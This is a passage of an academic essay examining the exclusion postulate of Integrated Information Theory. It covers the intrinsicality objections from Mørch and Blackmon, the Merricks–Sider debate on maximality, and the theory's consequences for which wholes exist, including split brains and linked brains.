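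To close the gap, Moon imagines that a mechanism in Mary's brain has two causes, one producing red and the other blue. If both causes contributed to the same experience, red and blue would be superposed at one place in her visual field. If they contributed to two experiences, the experiences would share a physical substrate and, Moon holds, would therefore overlap. Since either result would violate the axiom, each mechanism must have only one cause.

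The case of two experiences is the weak part of this argument. Moon supports it by arguing that if the same neurons contributed to seeing and hearing, we would expect synaesthesia, in which people hear colours or see sounds. But synaesthesia is a mixture within one person's experience, so it does not show that two separate experiences must share content whenever they share neurons, as defenders of exclusion need to establish.

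Moon also shows that choosing the maximum does not always leave a single cause. In Moon's example, a system has four units, A, B, C and D. Two candidate causes of the pair AB, the previous state of AB itself and the previous state of CD, tie for the highest integrated information, with a value of 3. The theory then cannot determine which one belongs to the experience, although the choice affects both the quality and the quantity of consciousness that it assigns. Krohn and Ostwald had raised this problem, known as the quale underdetermination problem, in 2017 with a calculated example of a three-way tie.

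Proposals for breaking such ties conflict. Oizumi and colleagues preferred the cause that involves more units, because it specifies information about more of the system. Krohn and Ostwald preferred the one that involves fewer, because it is more parsimonious, but this still left two of their three candidates tied. Moon would discard all the tied causes and take the next-highest one, because in IIT whatever makes no difference does not exist, and neither tied cause makes a difference. If the cause in AB were absent, the cause in CD would still give the mechanism the same integrated information, and vice versa.

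This solution is hard to accept. If two people lean on a door and either could hold it shut alone, the door stays shut when one leaves, but it does not follow that neither is holding it. Moon's rule also selects a cause with less integrated information than the ones it discards, which conflicts with the principle that what exists is what exists the most. Whole sets of units can also tie in φs, so ranking them by φs does not guarantee the one definite set that the argument is meant to establish.

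### Why the maximum?

The argument needs the principle of maximal existence because the axiom does not identify a border in the substrate. Hendren and colleagues acknowledge that experience shows only that it has the border it has, and they rely on the principle to find the corresponding border in the substrate. Albantakis and colleagues argue that, among overlapping candidates, the set with the highest φs has the greatest claim to exist as one thing. They add that if this is the reason to say that the set exists as one thing, it is also the reason to deny that the overlapping sets do.

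That conditional is correct, but critics dispute its first half. Someone who thinks any positive φs is enough would say that a set exists as one thing because it is irreducible, and that each irreducible set overlapping it does too, for the same reason. The principle also treats existence as a matter of degree when ranking the candidates but as all or nothing when selecting one. If one set exists less than another, one would expect it still to exist to some extent.

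The pair GH in the eight-unit network is a complex with a φs of 0.06. The trio ABC in the three-unit example has a higher φs, 0.13, but is not a complex because it overlaps AB, whose φs is higher still. A defense of the principle must therefore explain why two sets that share a unit cannot both exist.

The values in the three-unit example show how the alternatives would differ:

| Rule for being conscious | Which of A (below 0.10), AB (0.17) and ABC (0.13) qualify |
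|---|---|
| Any φs above zero | A, AB and ABC |
| φs above 0.10 | AB and ABC |
| φs above 0.15 | AB |
| Higher φs than every overlapping set | AB |

Neither introspection nor the mathematics provides a value for a threshold. This objection isn't decisive, since physics also has constants whose values are known only from measurement. But a threshold high enough to prevent overlap in one system might leave another with no conscious set.

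The rule that any positive φs is enough for consciousness is a more serious rival. Zero is not an arbitrary cutoff, since a set with a φs of zero can be cut somewhere without any loss. The rule gives every conscious set a definite border, so it satisfies the axiom as currently worded. It also avoids the objection, which Mørch made in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?* (2019), that being a maximum is not an intrinsic property.

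Its drawback is that it leaves the boundary problem unsolved. Mørch notes in her 2025 paper that each conscious brain would contain conscious neurons and molecules, and would itself be part of conscious societies and galaxies. Some philosophers think this would have absurd moral consequences. Jonathan Simon, for instance, argues that people with more neurons would contain more minds and so have a higher moral status. Mørch is not persuaded that such intuitions are any firmer than the original intuition against overlap. She also cites a reply from Luke Roelofs and Jeff Sebo, who suggest that the number of experiences may matter morally, rather than the number of subjects who share them.

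IIT's proponents Tononi and Koch reply that it is "more parsimonious to postulate the existence of a single cause-effect structure" than many overlapping ones "whose existence would make no further difference". On their view, the most irreducible set already accounts for what its units do, so crediting an overlapping set with the same causal work would count that work twice.

Parsimony is a weak reason for exclusion. Mørch points out that a thing's parts are not additional to it in the way a second thing would be. Blackmon makes the same point with a cake, which does not get smaller if one refuses to acknowledge its left and right halves. He adds that exclusion is less economical in another respect, because whether a set is conscious depends on what surrounds it as well as on the set itself.

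The excluded sets may also make a further difference. ABC's φs of 0.13 means that every permitted cut through it causes some loss, including a cut between AB and C. By IIT's own measure, then, ABC has causal power that AB and C do not have separately. Some of the interaction between A and B would count towards both AB and ABC, but this is a mistake only if one adds the two totals. Similarly, a child's weight counts towards the family's weight, yet both the child and the family have a weight. To show that AB and ABC compete, IIT's proponents would have to show that a unit's causal power can belong to only one whole, which is close to what exclusion asserts.

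### A different argument against overlap

Mørch agrees that conscious systems cannot overlap, but argues for this differently, building on work by Gregory Miller. Her argument relies on a view associated with David Hume, that a subject of experience is just a bundle of experiences unified with one another. Mørch adds that to form a complete subject, the bundle must not be unified with any experience outside it.

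Suppose that a sight, a sound and a smell make up one subject. If the sight and the sound also made up a smaller subject, they would have to be both unified with the smell, as parts of the larger subject, and not unified with it, as a complete subject on their own, which is a contradiction. There is no contradiction if, as Descartes held, a subject is distinct from its experiences, because two subjects could then share an experience. Mørch replies that nobody observes such subjects and that the unity of experience can be explained without them.

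Roelofs avoids the contradiction differently, by counting any unified set of experiences as a subject, even if it belongs to a larger unified set. The visual part of a person's experience would then be a subject in its own right. Mørch answers that we can easily conceive of that visual part without a subject of its own, but cannot conceive of a complete bundle without a subject. This makes her definition more plausible but does not show that Roelofs's is incoherent.

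Unlike the appeal to parsimony, Mørch's argument explains why overlapping subjects would exclude each other. But it applies to shared experiences, whereas the exclusion postulate applies to shared units. To connect the two, Mørch needs the same premise as Moon, that two conscious systems with a neuron in common must also share part of their experience. IIT gives some reason to doubt this premise, because a unit's causes and effects are calculated relative to a particular candidate set. The same neuron could therefore contribute different components to two different structures.

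Even with that premise, the argument does not favour φs. Mørch notes that other theories of consciousness could also rule out overlap, by counting as conscious only the system that is largest, most complex or even minimal in some respect. For example, one theory associates consciousness with a "global workspace" that makes information available throughout the brain, and its supporters could say that only the largest workspace is conscious. A ban on overlap would require some way to choose between overlapping sets, but choosing the one with the highest φs would depend on the principle of maximal existence.

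## Whether being a maximum is a property of the thing itself

If the set with the highest φs is the conscious one, no observer chooses its boundary, and in that sense the boundary is objective. People also call a feature objective when a thing has it regardless of what else exists. Philosophers call such a feature intrinsic. Mørch defines an intrinsic property of a thing as one that does not consist, even partly, in how other things are. All other properties are extrinsic.

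A person's height is intrinsic. Being the tallest person in a room is extrinsic, since someone can lose this distinction when a taller person walks in, without changing at all. The exclusion postulate puts being a complex in the same position as being the tallest:

| Feature | Does it depend on who describes it? | Does it depend on what lies outside the thing? |
|---|---|---|
| The stars of Orion forming a figure | Yes | Yes |
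| Being the tallest person in a room | No | Yes |
| Being 180 centimetres tall | No | No |
| Being a complex | No | Yes |

Consciousness, like height, seems to be a property of the thing itself. Changes outside a person seem to affect consciousness only through the changes they cause inside. People lose consciousness if the oxygen disappears from a room, but only because the lack of oxygen affects their brains. Mørch argues that if their brains miraculously carried on exactly as before, they would stay conscious. Under the exclusion postulate, however, a set of units is conscious only if it has more integrated information than every set that overlaps it, and many of those sets include units outside it. A change to those outside units could end its consciousness by raising the integrated information of an overlapping set, even if nothing inside it changed. David Chalmers raised this objection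 in a footnote in 2016, and Mørch and Blackmon later developed it into full arguments.

### Identical systems with different verdicts

For example, in the square of four units that illustrated the calculation of φs, all the units are off and the horizontal pair AC is a complex, which excludes A alone.

Suppose someone cuts the connection from A to C but leaves the one from C to A. A is off, and a unit that is off adds nothing to its neighbour's chance of being on, so for now C behaves as it would have with the connection intact. A keeps its state, its update rule and its inputs, and by the formulas of IIT 4.0 its φs is still 0.024. But C no longer depends on A, so the pair's φs falls to zero. A now overlaps no system with a higher φs and, at this grain, becomes a complex. According to the theory, a minimal experience begins in A because someone cut a wire that was carrying no signal.

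IIT's intrinsicality postulate counts only the power that a candidate has over itself. A keeps all of that power, even if it has lost its power to affect C. Mørch makes the same point with the two hemispheres of a brain, which could gain or lose separate consciousness if the fibres between them changed.

Blackmon states the objection in terms of duplicates, using a test from the philosopher David Lewis. Under this test, if a thing has an intrinsic property, any physical duplicate of it has that property too. A person's duplicate must have the same blood type and body temperature, but it could be somewhere else, with a different weight and no access to Wi-Fi.

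Blackmon then imagines a brain region T that is a complex, and a part of it, S, that exchanges signals with the rest of T. S is not conscious, because it overlaps T. He also imagines S\*, a physical duplicate of S that is not inside a brain. Simple devices that follow a fixed track feed S\* the same signals that S receives, at the same times. Since these devices do not respond to S\*, they do not form an integrated system with it. If none of its own parts has a higher value, S\* is a complex. S\* is therefore conscious and S is not, although the two are physically identical and receive identical signals.

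Several strange consequences follow. S is a zombie, a physical duplicate of a conscious being but without experience. Blackmon thinks that IIT probably commits its supporters to the view that zombies actually exist, since some simple conscious systems are likely to have duplicates inside more integrated ones. Neuroscientists could turn a person into a zombie by building the person's complex into a larger system with more integrated information, without changing how the complex developed. People who knew that they were conscious and that IIT was true could infer, without looking, that no larger system that includes them has more integrated information than they do.

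The zombies are less of a threat to physicalism, the view that everything is physical, than they may sound. In the usual argument against physicalism, the zombie lives in a world physically identical to ours, so no physical difference could explain why it lacks experience. S and S\* have different surroundings, and IIT's supporters can point to that difference. It is harder to explain why its surroundings should affect whether S is conscious. If S is complex enough to reason, both systems will go through the same steps to conclude that they are conscious, and S will be wrong but unable to discover the mistake by examining itself.

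### A grid of brains

In Mørch's best-known example, the outside change is as remote as possible. A grid is a network in which each element connects to a few neighbours in the same pattern. IIT implies that the Φ of a suitably connected grid grows without limit, in proportion to the number of its elements. Mørch's Φ corresponds to φs in IIT 4.0.

Mørch imagines ten brains connected in such a grid. The grid has some Φ, but far less than each brain has, so the ten people are still conscious and the grid is not. Engineers keep adding brains at the edge, which slowly raises the grid's Φ without changing that of each brain. Eventually, perhaps when they connect the trillionth brain, the grid's Φ exceeds that of any single brain. The grid becomes conscious, and every person in it loses consciousness at the same instant.

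The last brain affects its neighbours but is too far from most of the others to have any effect on them. They lose consciousness the way a woman becomes a widow at the moment her husband dies abroad, before any news reaches her. No signal has to travel faster than light, and nobody could use the grid to send one, because the brains would go on behaving as before. But becoming a widow doesn't by itself change what a woman experiences, whereas the people in the grid would stop experiencing anything.

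Mørch argues that, under IIT, a brain contributes to the grid if removing it without a replacement would make a difference, even if another device could replace it without changing the grid's structure. This is a reply to the doubt that exclusion applies to a grid whose brains are replaceable.

Tononi gave a different reply, which Mørch reports from personal communication. If the connections between a grid's elements are at all noisy, adding elements beyond a certain size no longer increases the grid's Φ. Real connections always have some noise, so a grid of brains might never have more Φ than a single brain. Mørch accepts this but notes that a noiseless grid still seems possible in principle, even if nobody could build one. She adds that the same reversal could happen physically in a grid whose elements are conscious but have much less Φ than a brain.

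The 2026 revision of φs weakens her appeal to a grid without noise, because a fully deterministic system now has a φs of zero at the level of its smallest units. Her grid would have to combine noiseless connections with brains that are noisy inside. But the point about simpler elements is enough to support the objection. If Tononi is right about noise, people need not worry that their neighbours' wiring will extinguish them, but their consciousness still depends on no such system existing. The pair AC shows that even small, noisy systems can exclude their parts.

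Mørch suspects that people confuse two kinds of dependence when they find it worse for consciousness to depend on something a trillion brains away than on something just outside the skull. It is puzzling for one event to cause another at a distance. But it isn't puzzling that a person stops being the tallest in a very large room when someone taller comes in at the far end. Anyone who accepts that consciousness could depend on a comparison has little reason to insist that the competitor be close.

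### Why rival theories face the same problem

Mørch does not conclude that IIT is worse off than other theories. She argues that almost any theory of consciousness has to reject at least one of three claims:

- Consciousness is intrinsic.
- Conscious systems do not overlap.
- Consciousness consists in more fundamental properties, such as physical ones.

To see why the claims conflict, suppose that consciousness consists in being a global workspace that shares information across the brain. A workspace will usually contain a slightly smaller workspace that leaves out one neuron. If being a workspace is enough for consciousness, both are conscious, and they overlap. Counting only the largest workspace would avoid this, but it would make consciousness extrinsic, because whether a workspace is the largest depends on what is attached to it. To keep consciousness intrinsic without allowing overlap,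 a theorist would have to say that consciousness is something in addition to the workspace.

This reasoning does not depend on the details of the workspace theory. Mørch also applies it to the Orch-OR theory of Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose, which links consciousness to coordinated quantum events inside neurons. Adding or removing a single event would usually leave another coordinated set, so this theory also needs a rule that selects the largest or most coordinated one.

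She allows some exceptions. Fundamental physical properties such as charge may be intrinsic without overlapping, but no current theory identifies human consciousness with one of these. A theorist could also require a workspace of some exact size, but brains differ too much for this to be plausible. Or a theorist could count only the smallest workspace. Being the smallest is intrinsic, because whether a workspace contains a smaller one depends only on its own parts. But a child's consciousness seems to grow with its brain, while the smallest workspace inside the brain could stay the same.

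These exceptions may be even weaker than Mørch suggests. A rule that selects the smallest workspaces prevents one conscious workspace from containing another, but two of the smallest could share some neurons. For example, swapping one neuron for its neighbour might produce a different workspace of the same size. Ruling out every kind of overlap seems to require comparing a system with its competitors.

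### Clouds, houses and a missing finger

In 1980 the philosopher Peter Unger described a version of this problem for ordinary objects, known as the problem of the many. A cloud has no sharp edge, so many slightly different collections of water molecules have an equally good claim to be it. Either there are many clouds where we see one, or there are none. Counting only the largest cloud does not help, because what belongs to a cloud is vague, so there will be many candidates for the largest one too.

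Unger thought "none" was not an option for consciousness. In 2004 he called it "a very disturbing suggestion" that many individuals in his situation were all tasting the same chocolate. He preferred a form of dualism in which many overlapping nervous systems together cause a single, non-physical experience. IIT avoids the vagueness that defeats the appeal to the largest cloud, because φs is precisely defined. Unless there is a tie, there should be a fact about which set has the most φs.

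The conflict with intrinsicality comes from a later debate about people and their parts. In *Against the Doctrine of Microphysical Supervenience*, Merricks (1998) attacked the view that the intrinsic properties of a whole depend only on its atoms and how they relate to one another. He imagined a conscious woman losing one atom from her finger. After the loss, the remaining atoms make up a conscious being. They were arranged the same way just before the loss, so on the view he attacked, they made up a conscious being then too. That being was not the woman, who had one more atom. By the same reasoning, there were a huge number of conscious beings where she was. Merricks insisted that there was only one, and concluded that her atoms and their relations to one another do not determine whether she is conscious.

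Sider (2003), in *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, replied that consciousness is extrinsic. He used a notion he had introduced in *Maximality and Intrinsic Properties* (2001). Roughly, a property is maximal if large parts of a thing that has it do not have it themselves. For example, all of a house except one window is not a second house. If such parts counted as houses, everyone who owned a house would own thousands. But that same part would have been a house if the window had never existed, so whether something is a house depends partly on what is attached to it. The same is true of rocks and cats.

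Sider thinks that "conscious" works the same way. He compares Mary, who has lost her right index finger, with Martha, who is exactly like her except that she still has the finger. Martha-minus, his name for all of Martha except that finger, is an exact duplicate of Mary. It has a working brain, and it laughs and speaks whenever Martha does. The only reason Sider can find to deny that it is conscious is that our concept of a conscious being applies only to the largest candidate. If nothing but Martha-minus existed, there would be no larger candidate, and it would be conscious.

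This last case also shows that a complex's consciousness could be extrinsic even if the complex could be conscious alone in the universe. Merricks had treated a thing's ability to have a property when nothing else exists as a mark of an intrinsic property, which would suggest, in IIT's defence, that the complex's consciousness is intrinsic. But a rock could also exist alone, and being a rock is still extrinsic, because the same lump would not be a rock if it were embedded in a larger one.

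In *Maximality and Consciousness*, Merricks (2003) accused Sider of accepting overlapping minds under another name. Sider needs a second property, consciousness\*, which Martha and Martha-minus share and which feels exactly like consciousness from the inside. The only reason Martha-minus isn't called "conscious" is that it is part of something larger. Merricks objected that if a multitude of beings in his shirt have all his experiences, it is no comfort that the word applies to only one of them. He added that people could then no longer know by introspection that they are conscious, because introspection could not distinguish consciousness from consciousness\*.

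IIT's supporters cannot use Sider's defence, for the reason Merricks gives. In Sider's account, maximality is a rule about how to use a word, and no experience is lost when a part fails to qualify. Sider agreed that one atom could not make the difference between a full range of human experiences and the inner life of a doorknob. But IIT's exclusion postulate allows a difference of that size to depend on a comparison. When the grid overtakes the brains, their owners no longer have any experiences of their own.

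### Allowing conscious systems to overlap

Blackmon would solve the problem by dropping exclusion. S and S\* could then both be conscious. He points out that a physical system and its parts can all have mass, volume and temperature, and that no scientist tries to determine which is the "winner". He sees no reason to treat consciousness differently.

He accepts that each brain would then contain an astronomical number of conscious systems. Merricks thinks that people who find this tolerable have not taken it seriously. If many conscious beings wear his shirt, some of them have a particular hair as a part and may not survive a haircut, so cutting his hair begins to look like murder. Many beings would wear his wedding ring, and many others his wife's. These worries assume that each overlapping being counts separately, an assumption that Roelofs and Sebo question.

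Without exclusion, IIT would also lose part of its explanation of unconsciousness. Mørch notes that a brain in deep sleep or under anaesthesia still has some integrated information. Exclusion lets a supporter say that the brain as a whole is unconscious because its integrated information is no longer a maximum. If the postulate is dropped, the brain should still have some experience in these states. A supporter could reply that the experience is dim and that people forget it. Mørch considers this coherent but somewhat ad hoc, since it is unclear why dim experiences should be impossible to remember.

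The greater difficulty is that dropping exclusion does not make consciousness intrinsic, because a system's integrated information also depends on its surroundings. Mørch credits Tononi with pointing this out to her. An investigator calculates a candidate system's effects with the units outside it as background, and a different background can give a different result.

Suppose a unit is on, and will be on at the next step if either it or its neighbour is on now. If the neighbour is off, the unit's own state determines its next state, so it has some power over itself. If the neighbour is on, the unit will be on next whatever its own state is, so it has no effect on itself and its φs is zero. In both cases the unit is on now and will be on next, so the neighbour's state changes the unit's φs without changing what the unit does.

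Blackmon recognizes this problem and compares integrated information to weight. An object weighs less on the Moon than on Earth, but physicists explain both weights by its mass, which stays the same. He proposes that IIT's developers look for a similar constant property that determines a system's integrated information in each environment. For the single unit, one candidate is the rule "on if either is on", which holds whatever the neighbour does. But under this rule the unit's φs still varies with its environment, and the rule does not single out one value as the amount of consciousness. Blackmon leaves open whether the underlying property would be consciousness.

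Other theories may not share this problem. Mørch sees no obvious reason why being a global workspace should depend on background conditions in this way. Someone who accepts overlapping minds but insists that consciousness is intrinsic therefore has a reason to prefer one of IIT's rivals.

### Making consciousness something further

For those who accept IIT, Mørch prefers giving up the claim that consciousness consists in more fundamental properties. Having the highest Φ would then cause consciousness without being identical to it. An extrinsic fact can cause an intrinsic one, as when losing a race makes someone's pulse rise.

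The simplest version is dualism, in which consciousness is non-physical. Its familiar problem is that physical events already seem to have sufficient physical causes, which leaves non-physical experience with no causal role. Mørch therefore turns to Russellian monism, named after Bertrand Russell, which holds that physics describes how matter behaves and how its parts relate to one another, but not what matter is in itself. Russellian monists think that matter is, in itself, consciousness or some simpler forerunner of it. Experience then has a role in the physical world without interfering in it.

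The usual version of Russellian monism does not solve this problem, because it holds that human consciousness consists of tiny amounts of consciousness in particles that are related in the right way. If being related in the right way means having the highest Φ, human consciousness is still extrinsic. Mørch prefers a fusion view, which William Seager has also developed. In this view, when particles come together in the right way, their consciousnesses merge into a single new one and no longer exist separately. The new consciousness takes over their causal role, so it has effects.

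IIT could supply the law that this happens when a system comes to have the highest Φ. IIT already implies something close to panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists almost everywhere, so its supporters would have to accept less that is new to them than others would in adopting the fusion view. Mørch adds that if systems tie for the highest Φ, fusion could happen in one of them at random. This solution is unavailable if consciousness is identical to a physical property, because what a thing consists in cannot be a matter of chance.

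The main drawback of the fusion view is that it adds a new fundamental law of nature, one that governs brains and other large systems but leaves no trace in physics. Mørch mentions another problem, about distance, in a note. She had defended remote dependence as a matter of comparison, not causation, but in the fusion view the comparison triggers a causal process. Connecting the trillionth brain in the grid would cause changes in all the others at once, which is the kind of action at a distance that people find troubling.

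Blackmon objects that this way out doesn't make consciousness intrinsic, because S\* is conscious and its physical duplicate S is not, whether maximal Φ causes consciousness or constitutes it. But he assumes that physical duplicates share all their intrinsic properties, which someone who takes consciousness to be a further fundamental property will deny. As Sider explains, Lewis defines duplicates as things whose parts share all their fundamental properties and relations. If consciousness is fundamental, S and S\* are not duplicates, because only S\* has it. Mørch can therefore call consciousness intrinsic without contradiction.

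Blackmon is right, though, that the surroundings still determine which of the two is conscious. Mørch's solution changes the nature of the thing inside the boundary but not where the exclusion postulate puts the boundary, so the boundary can still move if a competing system outside it gains integrated information.

### Accepting that consciousness depends on its surroundings

IIT's supporters can also accept that consciousness is extrinsic. Their axiom that experience is intrinsic says only that experience exists "for itself", and Mørch reads it as denying only that consciousness is purely extrinsic. She notes that a system can have causes and effects within itself, as the corresponding postulate requires, and still depend on other things.

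Barrett and colleagues defend the theory in a similar way. They grant that, under exclusion, matter outside a system helps determine whether it is conscious. But they argue that the two axioms are compatible, because intrinsicality means only that consciousness does not depend on any external observer's point of view. This fits the theory's own account of intrinsicality. Tononi (2024), in *Intrinsicality*, describes the postulate as a requirement to assess a system's causal power from the system's own perspective, not an observer's.

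The reply removes the contradiction by giving up the claim that a system is conscious because of its intrinsic properties, which concedes the objection. The boundary remains independent of observers, but supporters must accept Blackmon's verdict on S and S\* and the loss of consciousness in a sufficiently large grid. They can reasonably say that intuitions about such cases are weak evidence and that rival theories have to give up something equally attractive. But they can no longer argue that experience is independent of its surroundings because it exists "for itself".

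The concession also affects the theory's central claim, that the cause–effect structure of a complex fully explains its experience. In the square, cutting the wire to C leaves A's internal causes and effects practically unchanged, yet A has no experience before the cut and has one afterwards. The structure A specifies therefore cannot explain by itself why the experience exists. The explanation must also include the absence of a stronger competitor, which is not part of the structure.

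Supporters could answer that A was not an entity before the cut, because only the set that exists the most exists as one thing. Nothing then gains or loses consciousness while staying the same, since an entity begins to exist when the wire is cut. This answer makes A's existence, rather than its consciousness, depend on its surroundings. But Sider observes that the doctrine Merricks attacked covers existence as well as consciousness, since it implies that if some atoms compose an object, any atoms with the same properties and arrangement must compose one too. Supporters who give this answer have to reject that implication. If IIT's maximum also answers the special composition question, as McQueen and Tsuchiya propose, then two sets of parts can be exactly alike and arranged in exactly the same way, yet only one of them makes up a thing.

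## Which wholes exist if the rule is true

If a set of units must have more integrated information than any overlapping set to be a single thing, the exclusion postulate determines what exists as well as what is conscious. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, who are leading proponents of IIT, accept this in *Only what exists can cause* (2022). They argue that only such sets, called complexes, exist in their own right, while bodies, rocks and nations exist only for an observer.

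### Existing for oneself and existing for an observer

Tononi and colleagues start from experience, the one case in which existence is beyond doubt. A person's experience exists for that person, whether or not anyone else knows about it. They think a complex has this "intrinsic" or "absolute" existence because its causal structure meets all the theory's postulates, and that anything else with causal power exists only relative to a conscious being who can observe and manipulate it. They imagine a universe in which every conscious being has fallen into dreamless sleep, and they borrow Erwin Schrödinger's phrase "a play before empty benches" to describe it, because almost nothing in it would exist for anyone.

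Their principle of no free existence, that a unit can contribute to only one complex, restates the argument against counting the same causal power twice. It also applies to grain, the scale at which units are defined. If the units of a person's complex are minicolumns, groups of about 100 to 1,000 neurons, then neither the single neurons inside them nor the larger regions around them exist as further units.

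IIT's proponents compare the principle of maximal existence to the principle of least action in physics, and the principle of no free existence to the conservation laws. Tononi and Koch had also defended choosing the maximum by pointing out that many physical laws take this form. But the principle of least action picks out one path for a thrown ball, which could not have taken two. Overlapping sets of neurons are all present at once, so IIT's proponents need a further reason to think that only one of them exists.

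Things that are not complexes can still be highly integrated. Tononi and colleagues call the body a relative maximum because it has more integrated information than most overlapping systems, such as a combination of ears and shoes, but less than the complex inside the skull. They expect molecules, cells and societies to be relative maxima too. They write that when someone falls into dreamless sleep, there is in an absolute sense not even a body, only many smaller entities. The body still exists as much as before for a friend who is watching.

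If a rock has a φs, its value does not depend on who calculates it. The rock's boundary may therefore be as observer-independent as that of a complex, although "existing for an observer" can suggest that observers draw it as they draw Orion. The rock lacks a point of view of its own, so one could accept exclusion as a rule about consciousness and still hold that rocks exist. To deny that rocks exist, one has to add that only existence for oneself is existence proper. Tononi and colleagues call existence for oneself "the only existence worth having", but this concerns its value and does not show that there is no other kind. In *Consciousness and the Overton Window of Science, Part II*, Birch sees here the influence of idealism, the philosophical tradition that makes minds the basis of reality.

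### Cells, organs and animals

In biology and everyday thought, wholes can contain other wholes. A muscle cell is part of a heart, the heart is part of an animal, and all three exist. Under exclusion, if the cell is a complex, neither the heart nor the animal is one, and if a region of cortex is a complex, none of its neurons is a complex. Relative maxima of integrated information can nest, so Tononi and colleagues can keep the biologist's hierarchy, but only as a description for observers.

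The rule's answer to van Inwagen's question about when things compose a further thing falls between "never" and "always". It also supports his view that two people shaking hands do not compose a further thing, provided that they have less integrated information together than each person's brain has alone. But his question, applied to bricks and a house, assumes that the bricks exist. Tononi and colleagues treat the units of a complex as only an "operational basis" from which an investigator works out its causal structure, and hold that the structure is what exists. If the units also existed in their own right, each would overlap the whole it belongs to, violating the ban on overlap. Anyone who wants to use the maximum as a theory of composition must therefore exempt the units from the ban.

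The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) says that solutions to the puzzles about tables and trees almost always have an unpalatable consequence, such as filling the world with too many things. IIT avoids this particular consequence by denying full existence to nearly everything people would list as an object.

### A world tiled with complexes

According to Barrett and colleagues, exclusion means that each experience belongs to a patch of space and a window of time, and no two of these overlap. They conclude that complexes tile space and time without gaps, so all matter contributes to exactly one complex at any moment. The borders shift as matter moves and interacts. Most of these complexes have almost no experiential content, and Tononi and colleagues call them "ontological dust". Some of this dust lies inside the skull, for example in small loops of neurons in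 the cerebellum.

The exclusion postulate alone does not imply a tiling without gaps, because it limits each unit to at most one complex but does not require each unit to belong to one. In the three-unit example from IIT 4.0, AB is the complex. Every larger set that contains C also contains A or B, so AB excludes it, and C can only be a complex by itself. If a complex must have a higher φs than every set that overlaps it, C qualifies only if its own φs exceeds the 0.13 of ABC. If the investigator instead removes AB and repeats the search, any φs above zero is enough. The tiling therefore depends on repeating the search and on every leftover unit having some φs. A unit that does not influence itself has none.

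Tononi and Koch denied that consciousness is everywhere, giving the example of a grain of sand, which they treated as having no distinguishable states. One could reply that the sand's particles interact at a smaller scale. Koch has suggested that the three quarks in a proton form a tiny integrated system. But a lone electron is harder to assess, because IIT applies to discrete units and physicists describe particles as disturbances in continuous fields. Mørch (2018), in *Is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness Compatible with Russellian Panpsychism?*, concludes that IIT strongly suggests, but does not strictly entail, that all matter is conscious or part of something conscious. The tiling is likewise best understood as what IIT would imply if a future version covered all matter and gave every piece of it some integrated information.

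The postulate's treatment of grain supports the tiling of time. Tononi and Koch note that successive experiences in the same neurons should occupy separate windows, which would make the stream of consciousness a series of snapshots, each containing motion. The neurons that make up the complex can also change from one snapshot to the next. Exclusion sets a boundary at each moment, but it does not determine which later complex continues an earlier one.

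Barrett and colleagues do not think that a world full of tiny experiences counts against the theory. For those who dislike the idea, they suggest calling these experiences "proto-conscious" and reserving "conscious" for structures rich enough to compare with a waking adult's experience. Someone would have to decide how rich a structure must be, so this boundary would depend on a human choice, unlike the boundaries of the wholes themselves.

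### Splitting one brain and joining two

Tononi simulated a divided brain in 2004. The model had two groups of eight elements, representing the hemispheres, with two-way links between them like those of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres. One further element sent signals to all the others. With the links intact, the 16 elements formed a complex with a Φ of 72 bits. When he cut the links, each group became a complex with a Φ of 61 bits.

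The shared input still joined the two halves into a larger complex with a low Φ. The 2004 theory allowed this complex to exist alongside the other two, but exclusion now rules it out. Exclusion compares the Φ values of individual sets and does not add them up, so a whole with 72 bits would exclude two halves with 61 bits each, even though the halves total 122 bits.

In another simulation, a complex of 12 elements had "visual" and "auditory" groups linked only through a third group. When Tononi inactivated the auditory group, the complex shrank to the other eight elements and its Φ fell only from 61 to 57 bits. So a subject can lose a third of its units without splitting or losing much integrated information.

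Tononi and Koch predict that a real brain would divide suddenly. If someone gradually weakened the 200 million fibres of the corpus callosum, at some point a minimal further change would turn one experience into two. This would happen when the Φ of the whole brain fell below that of each hemisphere.

They cite split-brain patients, whose corpus callosum has been surgically cut, as evidence that such a division occurs. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* describes typical experiments, in which the patient looks at a fixed point between two screens that also hide the hands, and researchers flash images. The patient may say one answer while the left hand points to another. In other respects the hemispheres seem to share information, which has led some philosophers to propose two partly overlapping minds. Mørch describes a similar debate about the Hogan twins, who are joined at the head.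 Tatiana can see through both of Krista's eyes, while Krista can see through only one of Tatiana's.

IIT does not allow partial overlap, so in each case its supporters must say that there is either one subject or two. They can explain the shared information without overlap, because signals from outside a complex can affect what happens within it. Two separate subjects could receive the same visual input and each have their own experience. The patients' and twins' reports are consistent with both this account and partial overlap. Surgery also shows only the result of disconnection, not whether a gradual disconnection would produce a sudden split.

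Joining two brains should have the opposite effect. Two people in conversation form a system with some integrated information, but much less than either brain has, so Tononi and Koch recognize two subjects and no third. In a small model of this situation, five complexes with a Φ of 0.19 each interact within a larger system whose Φ is 0.03. If a future device linked two brains closely enough, the Φ of the pair would exceed that of each person, and a single "über-mind" would replace both minds.

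Two on/off units are enough to show the switch. Suppose that both are off, and that each has a 5% chance of being on at the next step, plus 5 percentage points if it is on now, plus a further amount if the other unit is on now. The formulas of IIT 4.0 give these values as that last influence grows:

| Influence of the other unit (percentage points) | φs of each unit alone | φs of the pair | Complexes |
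|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0199 | 0.0041 | Each unit |
| 4.7 | 0.0203 | 0.0200 | Each unit |
| 4.8 | 0.0203 | 0.0205 | The pair |
| 10 | 0.0208 | 0.0458 | The pair |

Between the second and third rows, changing one probability by a tenth of a percentage point replaces two subjects with one. This happens because the order of the φs values changes, although none of the values changes abruptly.

### Swarms, antheads and nations

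If two linked brains could become one mind, larger groups might too. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam ruled this out by stipulating that no organism that can feel pain has parts that can separately feel pain. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single thing in pain. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls rules of this type anti-nesting principles. Under the general form of such a principle, a conscious whole cannot have conscious parts.

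Under Putnam's principle, a whole with conscious parts is never conscious itself. Ned Block pointed out the awkward result that if tiny conscious organisms moved into someone's brain and did the work of its neurons, that person would lose consciousness while behaving exactly as before. Exclusion is broader, since it also forbids partial overlap between conscious systems, but it can allow the whole to be conscious instead of its parts. If the person's brain had more integrated information than any of the organisms, the person would stay conscious and the organisms would lose consciousness.

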